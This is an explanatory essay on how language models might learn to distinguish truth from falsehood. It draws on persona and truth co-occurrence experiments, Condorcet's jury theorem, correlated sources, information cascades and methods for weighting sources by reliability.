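No author is right about everything, so a model that only imitates individuals would have no reason to develop a general representation of truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how one could arise. Authors who tend to be right may have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could group them into a single "truthful persona" and use it to predict what they would say on new subjects. (The paper defines truthful text as text that fits what most experts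 in a field agree on, so its "truth" is closer to expert consensus.)

In their first experiment, Joshi and colleagues asked Alpaca, a tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA and trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether its answer would be truthful. The probe did better than guessing, with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 is a measure of accuracy that allows for one kind of answer being more common. They think the probe probably picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it. A model could represent either without representing truth.

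They then trained Alpaca further on answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. For comparison, they trained versions on ordinary trivia and on web search questions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
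| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Web search questions | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

A model can't learn about the climate from a fact about blood types, so Joshi and colleagues infer that training changed something general. But they also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn that without learning anything about truth. On the other set of misconceptions, training on true answers added only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each figure, while training on false answers took away 23. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can switch into repeating misconceptions than that it can switch into telling the truth.

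To control the training data, the researchers built an artificial world of arithmetic. Each operator had two readings, such as addition and subtraction, so 3 op 2 could equal 5 or 1. For each operator, they picked one reading at random and called it true. Each equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one corpus, two agents used the true reading of every operator at least 80% of the time and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group.

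In small models trained from scratch on the first corpus, a probe could more easily predict whether the next answer would be truthful, even for operators the probe had not seen. In a related test, some agents never used one of the operators in training. When the corpus contained a truthful group, the model predicted that an agent who had been truthful so far would use the "true" reading of that operator, and that an untruthful agent would use the other reading. Without such a group, the model's predictions showed no clear pattern, and it predicted the wrong reading for the most truthful agent.

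The models also seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. Probes recovered the "true" answer 92% to 100% of the time and the "false" one 79% to 96% of the time, whichever agent's name came first. They recovered answers to an unrelated operation less than half the time. Sturgeon and colleagues found something compatible with this in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger, tuned model. When prompted to play a historical figure, it always answered questions about its identity in character, but its truth-probe scores changed little. After brief training on a character's answers, it reasoned from the character's false beliefs in only 34.5% of follow-up questions.

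### One hidden bit

In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the agents' names help the model group the agents. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a model can separate true statements from false ones without names or differences in style. Their explanation, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then predict that more are likely to follow.

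In their artificial corpus, each sequence has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". A hidden bit determines whether the sequence is true. In true sequences, which make up a share ρ of the corpus, both attributes are correct. In false ones, both are drawn at random from the *k* possible attributes.

Consider how well a model can predict the second attribute once it has memorised the correct ones. If it ignores the hidden bit, its best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k* and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/*k*. When *k* is large, the average loss in bits is about

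−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂((1 − ρ)/*k*)

A model that knows the bit has a loss of 0 on true sequences and log₂ *k* on false ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ *k*. Subtracting this from the first loss gives the benefit of knowing the bit:

gain = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ. It is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, because a model that assumes every sequence is true is then rarely wrong.

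The model can infer the bit from the first pair. A wrong attribute means the sequence is false, while a correct one could appear in a false sequence only by luck. With 512 attributes and half the sequences true, a correct first attribute means the second has a 99.8% chance of being correct too.

### How one layer does it

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a model with a single layer that averages information from the tokens so far. As it trains, it learns to make two changes for each token. For a subject such as France, it adds a component for Paris and subtracts one for France. For the attribute Paris, it adds France and subtracts Paris. A true pair therefore cancels out:

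(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

The false pair "France, Rome" leaves four components:

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

This makes the activation longer for false pairs than for true ones, but a linear probe cannot measure length directly. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe can separate the two classes at the first attribute until the model normalises its activations by rescaling them all to the same length. Suppose the four leftover components each have size 1 and the rest of the activation has a squared length of 2. The total length is then √2 (1.41) for a true pair and √6 (2.45) for a false one. Normalisation divides by these lengths, so a component of size 1 that appears in every sequence, such as the marker for a token's position, becomes 0.71 after a true pair and 0.41 after a false one. A linear probe can then separate the two classes using that component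 alone.

Normalisation also changes the prediction, because larger components produce more confident probabilities. After a true pair, the model gives a high probability to the attribute it has memorised, while after a false one it spreads its probability more widely.

A one-layer model learned in two phases when training adjusted every part of it. In a corpus with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, it memorised the attributes within 1,000 batches and predicted the correct one even in false sequences. True and false sequences suddenly became linearly separable much later, after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute in false sequences. Raising the share of true sequences to 99.9% delayed the separation but did not prevent it. With no false sequences at all, the separation never appeared in this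 version of the model.

Small transformers with up to nine layers showed the same two phases when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on short English sentences, paired so that both were true or both false. In Pythia-6.9B, a base model trained on ordinary text, the phases overlapped. Between training steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it recalled rose from 24% to 88%, while a probe's AUROC for detecting whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The separation between true and false built up gradually over many layers in Pythia, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation produced it. Prediction can produce a truth direction through their one-layer mechanism, but large models probably develop one differently.

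### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues checked the hypothesis on real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled how certain each event was. About 2.1% of the 71,274 event mentions had the label "certain-false". When two mentions came from the same article, both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

The effect is statistically clear but small. These rates imply that knowing one mention's label reduces uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0003 bits, whereas a perfect link, as in the artificial corpus, would reduce it by 0.15 bits. A long article contains many statements, so a model could gain more by combining them. A larger problem is that the annotation scheme labels an event certain-false when the text presents it as not having happened. An article that correctly reports that a strike was called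 off and that nobody resigned contains two such events and no false statement. The figures show that negative reports cluster, which is weak evidence that errors do.

If the hypothesis is right, a model should be less likely to give a correct answer after false statements. Researchers tested this by having Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. They then took the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences and added three times that difference to the activations at layer 11. This generally raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the direction affects the model's output.

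The drop fits the hypothesis, but a model might also copy the pattern of false examples even if it has not learned that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. The false sentences also named languages that would rarely be linked to those people in the training text, so the drop could be a response to unusual claims rather than to falsehood.

### Two communities

In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial corpus, the "true" attribute is the most frequent one and the errors are random. Errors that authors share are not random. Suppose half the documents in a corpus come from a community that names the capitals of France, Italy and Spain as Paris, Rome and Madrid. The other half come from a community that always names Marseille, Milan and Barcelona. Each document has one author and mentions several countries.

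A model that ignores the author has to split its probability evenly between two cities, which gives a loss of 1 bit. A model that has inferred the author's community from an earlier sentence has zero loss. The 1-bit difference is the same as in the artificial corpus with half its sequences true, so training pushes the model just as strongly to learn that there are two groups.

But the model cannot learn from the corpus which group is right. The same documents would exist in a world where Marseille was the capital of France, so any method of training on them would give the same results in both worlds. A researcher who labelled Paris, Rome and Madrid as the true capitals could train a probe on the model's activations that predicts those labels very well, and a researcher from the other community would find the same direction with its sign reversed.

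When errors are random, the truthful authors stand out because they agree with each other, which makes their statements predictable. Each of the other authors' errors takes log₂ 512, or 9 bits, to encode. If the errors are consistent, the other authors agree with each other too, and the only remaining clue is which group is larger, if they differ in size.

The experiments on the speaker account fit this analysis. Andreas's network separated A authors from B authors although neither set of beliefs was the true one. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the reading that counted as true could have been chosen at random, so their "truthful persona" is one of two consistent groups. Krestnikov's models, trained on equal numbers of correct solutions and solutions that followed one false rule, did not prefer the correct ones.

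Common misconceptions can be harder still, because the people who hold them do not form a separate community. Someone who writes that Eve ate an apple will usually name the right capital of France, so the true statements around the claim about the apple do not indicate that it is false. They might even make the error more likely. In the one-layer model, a true context increases confidence in whatever attribute the model has memorised, which for the fruit in Eden would be the most common answer, an apple.

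A model can learn which community is right only from text in which the two sets of answers have different consequences. Suppose that members of both communities also report where they saw each country's parliament meet, and that 95% of these reports name the first community's capital. For a country whose parliament no document has mentioned, a model that treats the communities alike has to split its probability evenly between the two cities, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that has learned whose answers fit the reports can give the first community's city 95%, for an average loss of 0.29 bits. The model can therefore reduce its loss by learning which community is more reliable about parliaments.

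Quotations of Genesis 3:6, which mention only "fruit", could do the same for the question about Eden, and records of patients' recoveries could do so for the cause of beri-beri. If a disputed claim leaves no such trace in the text, the model can only rely on how accurate the same authors were on claims that did.

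## When does agreement among sources point to the truth?

When no measurements or outcomes bear on a disputed claim, a model can only go by what people say about it, like a person who cannot check the claim. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have worked out when a majority of fallible sources is likely to be right. More sources help only if they are more often right than wrong and do not all make the same mistakes.

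### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of *n* sources gives the right one with probability *p*. The sources are independent, which means that once the truth is fixed, one source's error tells us nothing about another's. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

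P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* sources are right. Take three sources that are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one source. Larger groups do better:

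| Number of sources | Majority right if each is 60% reliable | Majority right if each is 40% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 51 | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

This follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of right answers settles closer to *p*, so it becomes less likely to fall on the wrong side of one half. If each source is right only 40% of the time, consulting enough of them makes the majority almost certain to be wrong, for the same reason.

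When each source is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, adding sources makes the majority more reliable, but slowly. List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* that a majority of 1,001 sources that are each 51% reliable is right 73.7% of the time.

The sources need not be equally reliable. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that in a large enough group, the majority is almost certain to be right if the average reliability is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. This rule can fail in small groups. In one of their examples, three people are each right 80% of the time and two are always wrong. The group's average reliability is 48%, but the majority is right 51.2% of the time, because that is how often the three reliable people are all right at once.

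### More than two answers

Most factual questions have many possible wrong answers. List and Goodin extended the Condorcet jury theorem to these questions by replacing the majority with a plurality, the answer that gets more votes than any other. If each source is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer becomes almost certain to win in a large group, even when the sources are wrong most of the time.

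How the errors are distributed then makes a great difference. In each row below, 101 independent sources are right 40% of the time, and a tie counts as a loss:

| How the other 60% divides | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|
| All on one wrong answer | 2.1% |
| 35% and 25% | 69.2% |
| 30%, 20% and 10% | 87.3% |
| 10% on each of six wrong answers | over 99.9% |

The sources are equally reliable in every row, but the right answer wins when their errors are spread over many answers and loses when the errors are concentrated on one. If 40% of writers on Genesis had said that the text doesn't name the fruit, that answer could easily have been the most common if the rest had divided among wheat, grapes, citrons and figs, but not if they had all settled on the apple.

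### What a single count implies

Condorcet's theorem describes how often majorities are right. Someone who has already counted the answers to a particular question can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the leading answer is to be true. Return to two answers and sources that are 60% reliable whichever answer is true. Each source in favour of an answer multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each source against it divides them by 1.5. With *a* sources in favour and *b* against,

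odds = prior odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵃ⁻ᵇ

If the odds were even to begin with, a count of 60 against 40 raises them to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1.

The formula depends only on the margin, so a unanimous 20 would be equally strong evidence. A narrow margin is weaker evidence than the majority's overall accuracy suggests. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

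The calculation also requires knowing how reliable the sources are, which we cannot work out from the count alone. Goodin points out that a 60–40 split in a large vote fits an average reliability of either 0.60 or 0.40. If it is 0.40, a count of 60 to 40 gives odds of 3,325 to 1 against the majority. We need other information to choose between the two figures, such as how often the same sources were right on questions whose answers we know.

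Now suppose the 100 sources are web pages copied from ten original articles, ten pages per article. The originals split 6 to 4, so the pages split 60 to 40. There are only ten independent judgments, so the odds that the leading answer is true are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. That is a 69% chance, compared with 99.97% if all 100 pages had been independent.

Uneven copying can make the minority answer more common than the majority one. If websites copied each of the four minority articles 16 times and each of the other six 6 times, 64 of the 100 pages would give the minority answer.

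### Correlated sources

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that sources are independent, in the sense jury theorems require, just because they don't influence one another. They may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods, and anything that misleads one of them is then likely to mislead the others.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reviews how mathematicians have dealt with the problem, including a 1989 model by Boland and colleagues in which group members sometimes copy an "opinion leader". Suppose that everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and that each follower copies the leader with probability *c*. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right with probability 0.6(1 − *c*). If *c* is less than 1/6, this probability is above one half, so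 a large group outvotes a mistaken leader and is almost always right. If *c* is greater than 1/6, the majority makes the same mistakes as the leader and is right only 60% of the time, no better than one person.

Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a large group still becomes almost certain to be right if the average correlation between voters is low enough. In the leader example, when *c* is 0.2, the correlation between two followers is *c*², or 0.04, which is already too high.

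A common way to summarise correlation is the effective number of sources, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give it as

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two sources. It is the number of independent sources whose average would vary as much as the average of the *n* correlated ones. In the copying example, each page is perfectly correlated with 9 of the other 99 and uncorrelated with the rest, so *r* is 1/11 and the effective number is exactly 10. If *r* is 0.1, then 100 sources are worth 9.2 independent ones and 1,000 are worth 9.9. However many we add, the number never exceeds 1/*r*, which here is 10.

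The effective number measures how much chance variation is left after averaging. It leaves out any error that all the sources share. For estimates of a quantity, Fortuna and Bertalanič write the average squared error as

*b*² + σ²/effective number

where σ² is the variance of a single estimate and *b* is the shared bias. More sources can reduce the second term, down to a limit, but they do nothing to *b*². If everyone who estimates the length of a wall uses a tape measure that is 2% short, the average of a million estimates will be off by 2%.

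For questions with right and wrong answers, the effective number also fails to show how often the majority is right. Suppose that two groups of sources each answer a long list of two-choice questions, and that the only thing that makes their errors correlated is that some questions are harder than others:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 80% of the list, each source 70% reliable | 50% of the list, each source 80% reliable |
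| Harder questions | 20% of the list, each source 20% reliable | 50% of the list, each source 40% reliable |
| Average reliability | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation between sources | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Most the effective number can be | 6 | 6 |
| Questions a very large majority gets right | 80% | 50% |

The groups are the same on every summary figure, yet the majority is right on 80% of the questions in one group and 50% in the other. The important quantity is the share of questions on which most sources are wrong, which can't be calculated from average reliability and average correlation.

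### When everyone has the same evidence

In the opinion leader model, a large enough group can still find the truth if its members copy rarely enough. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, described a kind of dependence that adding more people cannot overcome. Condorcet's theorem treats each juror's vote as a separate signal of the facts. But in a courtroom, all the jurors base their votes on the same body of evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, the hair misleads every juror.

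In their model, each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' readings are independent given the evidence. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But the ideal observer is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth.

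Suppose that the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time and that each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time. The majority verdict is then right 70% of the time with 11 jurors and 88% of the time with 101, and it can't be right more than 90% of the time however many jurors there are.

The odds after a particular vote have a limit as well. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at first, a vote of 60 to 40 gives

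(0.9 × 1.5²⁰ + 0.1)/(0.1 × 1.5²⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 9 to 1

instead of 3,325 to 1. A unanimous jury of ten million would also leave the odds at 9 to 1. Dietrich and List conclude that if proof beyond reasonable doubt requires more certainty than the evidence allows, no jury vote can supply it.

An observer who knew the truth could see directly that the jurors' votes are dependent. Before any votes, the observer would give a juror in the example a 42% chance of being wrong. After ten jurors in a row voted wrongly, the observer would suspect that the evidence was misleading and raise the next juror's chance of error to 57%. If the jurors were independent in Condorcet's sense, the estimate would stay at 42%.

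New evidence can raise the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, so that each extra doctor adds new information instead of rereading the old. Even then, something about the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable. Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group is practically infallible depends on ruling out all such common influences.

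Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's assumptions with weaker ones, under which people may be misled on some questions but tend to be right more often than wrong. They proved that, under these assumptions, "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

### Information cascades

People with different evidence can still be only as reliable as a very small group if they answer one after another. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this leads to an "information cascade", in which everyone sensibly ignores their own evidence and follows those who came before.

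Suppose people take turns choosing between two answers. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. Each person sees all the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and gives whichever answer seems more likely. If the two seem equally likely, the person goes by their own evidence.

The first person has only their own evidence to go by. If the second person's evidence agrees with the first answer, they repeat it. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and by the tie-breaking rule the second person gives the other answer. Later people can therefore infer each person's evidence from the first two answers. If those answers match, the third person gives the same answer even when their own evidence points the other way, because it is outnumbered two to one. The third answer then adds no information, so everyone after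 the third person is in the same position. If the first two answers differ, the third person starts again from even odds.

A cascade therefore begins as soon as a pair of people agree. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and on the wrong one with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the cascade is right with probability

0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69%

These are odds of 2.25 to 1, the same as for the ten originals that split 6 to 4. After ten people, there is a 97% chance that a cascade has begun, and it can then grow to a million people without improving those odds. If the million had written down their own evidence before seeing anyone else's answer, the majority would have been practically certain to be right.

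If people instead toss a coin when the answers seem equally likely, the second answer is less informative, and the cascade is right only 63% of the time.

An outsider who took the answers for independent judgments would greatly overestimate the evidence behind them. If a hundred identical answers came from independent sources, the odds would be 1.5¹⁰⁰ to 1, an 18-digit number, but in the cascade those answers contain only two people's evidence.

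### Do followers add any evidence?

In a cascade, the followers' answers provide no evidence because the followers would have given them whether or not they were true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a general version of this argument in 2001, while discussing how a layperson should choose between rival experts. He gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Once we know the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement gives us no further reason to believe it, however many followers there are.

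In terms of odds, the strength of a follower's agreement is

P(follower agrees | the source's claim is true)/P(follower agrees | the source's claim is false)

When a follower agrees with a source, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by the follower's chance of accepting the source's true claims divided by its chance of accepting the false ones. A blind follower accepts both equally often, so this ratio is 1 and its agreement doesn't change the odds. A follower who accepts 90% of the source's true claims and 60% of its false ones has a ratio of 1.5, so its agreement raises the odds as much as agreement from an independent source that is right 60% of the time.

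David Coady replied to Goldman in 2006 that people who simply defer to an expert may still have chosen the expert well. If they are good at recognising who is reliable, a large following is a reason to trust an expert. This is true, but a following is evidence about the source rather than the particular claim, so it can raise our confidence in the claim only so far. Suppose a writer is either right 80% of the time or guessing between two answers. A large and discerning readership could convince us that the writer is the reliable kind, but it could never raise the odds that the writer's latest claim is true above 4 to 1.

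Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that the usual focus on independence is a mistake. People who rely on someone else's word often still use their own judgment. They watch for signs that the source is unreliable, compare what they are told with what else they know, and would change their minds if something looked wrong. Their agreement therefore adds some evidence even though they depend on the source.

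Goldman's argument holds for blind followers, and Lackey is right that many real followers are not blind. But followers add independent evidence only if they would notice different problems. If a hundred editors accept a claim because none of them knows the one fact that would expose it, their checks all fail for the same reason and together provide little more evidence than one check. Most people who repeat that the fruit in Eden was an apple have probably never compared the claim with the text, so their agreement adds very little to that of the people they learned it from.

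### Agreement and coherence

Agreement can be strong evidence even among witnesses who are usually wrong. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to each other. If the story were false, they would be very unlikely to all tell it.

Suppose two witnesses independently name one of 1,000 equally likely suspects. Each names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 999 at random. The probability that both name the culprit is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that both name the same innocent person is 999 × (0.9/999)², or about 0.0008. If they agree, the odds are about 12 to 1 that they are right, although each alone is wrong nine times out of ten.

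Like Condorcet's theorem, the example assumes that the witnesses do better than chance and that they judge independently. If they were guessing, each would name the culprit one time in a thousand, and when they agreed they would still be right only one time in a thousand. If they had both seen the same innocent man's photograph in a newspaper, the photograph could explain why they both named him.

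In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson generalized this into an objection to the idea that beliefs are likely to be true because they fit together. He showed that agreement among witnesses gives them no credibility if they have none individually. He also proved a stronger result that holds even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible. No measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true than a less coherent one, other things being equal. Whether greater coherence goes with truth depends on facts about the witnesses that their reports don't include.

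The two communities with rival lists of capital cities illustrate this, since both lists are perfectly coherent and only one is true.

### The plurality in a language model

These results apply to language models because, if a model matches frequencies, its top answer is the one that would win a plurality vote among the relevant passages.

If the passages were independent and each was more likely to give the true answer than any other answer, the model's top answer would almost always be true, even if the model gave it a probability of only 0.4. But if many passages share an error, the top answer is that error, which probably happens on many TruthfulQA questions.

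The probability a model gives an answer does not measure how strong the evidence for it is. A frequency-matching model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 when 60 of 100 passages support it, whether the passages are independent or copied from ten originals. If each original judgment is 60% reliable, the answer is 99.97% likely to be true in the first case and 69% in the second. To make a well-founded estimate of how likely the answer is to be true, the model would need to learn how the passages came to agree.

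### A chess model that beat its teachers

A model trained to imitate many people can perform better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a fixed limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

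The researchers then had the models play 100 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at each of three difficulty levels. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicted for that move, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

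Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a perfect imitator that picks moves at the probabilities it predicts cannot be expected to do better than the best player it imitates. Those probabilities are the average of the players' own, so its expected result is the average of theirs. Using a low temperature instead turns the average into a majority vote.

Their theory covers players who are good at different things. Suppose there are five players and five equally common types of position, with ten possible moves in each position. Each player always finds the best move in one type of position and moves at random in the others, so each finds it 28% of the time overall. In any position, averaging the five players' probabilities gives the best move a probability of (1 + 4 × 0.1)/5 = 0.28 and every other move 0.08. A model that picks moves with these probabilities also finds the best move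 28% of the time, but one that always picks the most probable move finds it every time.

The measurements fit this account. For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The change also raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by over 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and if different players make different mistakes, a vote removes those mistakes.

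The theory may also explain why the third model failed. Among players rated up to 1500, moves in common positions varied less than among weaker players. Zhang and colleagues propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does so. If the stronger players overlook the same things, voting can't correct those mistakes. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because there are only three models and the groups of players differ in other ways too.

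The researchers also tested pretrained language models on questions about short Wikipedia passages, where lower temperatures improved the answers. They claim only that the effect removes errors that differ between people, and they have no evidence that it produces solutions no human expert could have found.

### Where passages differ from voters

The proofs assume that all experts contribute equally and face the same kinds of position. Web text does not meet these conditions, and a collection of passages differs from an electorate in several ways.

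Sources can agree because they copy one another. Developers usually remove identical and nearly identical documents before training, but an article that restates another in new words will generally survive. A thousand passages about the fruit in Eden could therefore descend from a few dozen sources, and the training loss does not reduce their weight to account for this.

Some people also write more than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 people give the right answer and write one passage each, while the other 40 are enthusiastic about the wrong answer and write three each. The wrong answer then appears in 120 passages and the right answer in 60. This imbalance can also favour the truth, since people who know that a popular belief is false may write about it more.

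A model can give a minority answer when the majority answer is worded in several ways. Suppose 60% of passages say that Genesis does not name the forbidden fruit, and 40% say "an apple". If the 60% is split equally among three wordings that begin differently, each has only 20%, so a model that picks the most probable next token could write "an apple". Semantic confidence avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning.

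The largest difference between a model and an election is that a model generalises. It uses the same parameters for every question, while an election counts only the ballots cast on the question at hand. The chess models had to generalise because nearly every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so there are no earlier moves from that position to count. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' activations placed similar positions near each other, which suggests how the models could apply what players did in one position to another.

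Generalising can make a model more accurate than a majority vote of its sources. If it learns which sources are reliable, it can give them more weight, in line with Bayes' rule. If all the sources are independent, one that is 90% reliable outweighs three that are 60% reliable and disagree with it, because the odds favouring its answer are 9 to 1, against a combined 1.5³, or about 3.4, to 1 for theirs. Zhang and colleagues note that such weighting might let a model outperform the experts it learned from even without a low sampling temperature. A model can also learn a rule, such as how to multiply, and apply it where most of the written answers are wrong.

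But generalising can also introduce errors that few of the sources made. For example, a model may label frogs as reptiles because they seem similar. A model also has to infer reliability from the text itself. Li and colleagues' model learned to rely on the invented newspapers that other biographies agreed with. If those biographies had copied one another, the model would have been treating repetition as evidence of reliability.

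## Can the truth be recovered when most sources are wrong?

When most sources give the same wrong answer, counting them only makes the error look well supported. To correct the error, an observer needs other information, such as how reliable each source is, which sources copied from others, or what people expect others to say. Methods that use this information can succeed, but each depends on assumptions that may fail when a misconception is common. Researchers have also polled language models, with mixed results, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

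### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Sasahara and colleagues point out that a user who sees only a panel's verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. Knowing how confident the members are does not solve the problem. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) showed this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* with two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (no, Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (yes).

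In their model, everyone reasons perfectly from shared background knowledge and their own single piece of private evidence. Everyone also knows how people would vote if the answer were yes and how they would vote if it were no.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" before any private evidence | 58% | 33% |
| "Yes" votes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
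| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" votes that people predict, on average | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The confidence figures come from Bayes' rule. For a "yes" voter on Philadelphia, the calculation is

(7/12 × 20/21)/(7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions but the correct answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Prelec and colleagues also proved more generally that such data are compatible with any of the possible answers being correct.

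### Weighting sources by reliability

If we know how reliable each source is, a minority can outweigh a majority. With two possible answers and independent errors, a source that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the best rule is a vote in which each source has the weight

*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. The better source outweighs four of the weaker ones but not five. A source that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so its vote counts against the answer it gives.

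*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to *K* possible answers by giving each source the weight ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). It proves that no other rule is more accurate on average if the sources' errors are independent and the options appear in random order. The weighted vote is also more accurate than any single source, unless one source has at least as much weight as all the others together.

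### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Measuring a source's reliability normally requires an answer key. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that doesn't need one. It starts by treating the most common answer to each question as correct. It then estimates each source's error rates from those answers, and uses the error rates to recompute how probable each answer is. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much. In the final estimates, a few reliable sources may outweigh many poor ones.

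The idea works because reliable sources agree with each other more often than unreliable ones do. Let *a* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a source that is always right and 0 for one that guesses between two answers. If each source is equally reliable whichever answer is true, two independent sources agree with probability (1 + *a*₁*a*₂)/2. Suppose that sources 1 and 2 agree on 66% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The products of their *a* values are then 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, so

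*a*₁² = 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64

This gives *a*₁ = 0.8, so source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses no known answers, gives 70% for source 2 and 60% for source 3.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Sources that were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that the sources are mostly better than chance. On a list of only common misconceptions, the method would then give the most weight to whoever believed the most misconceptions. On a mixed list, it could correct a misconception if the people who reject it also know more about other subjects.

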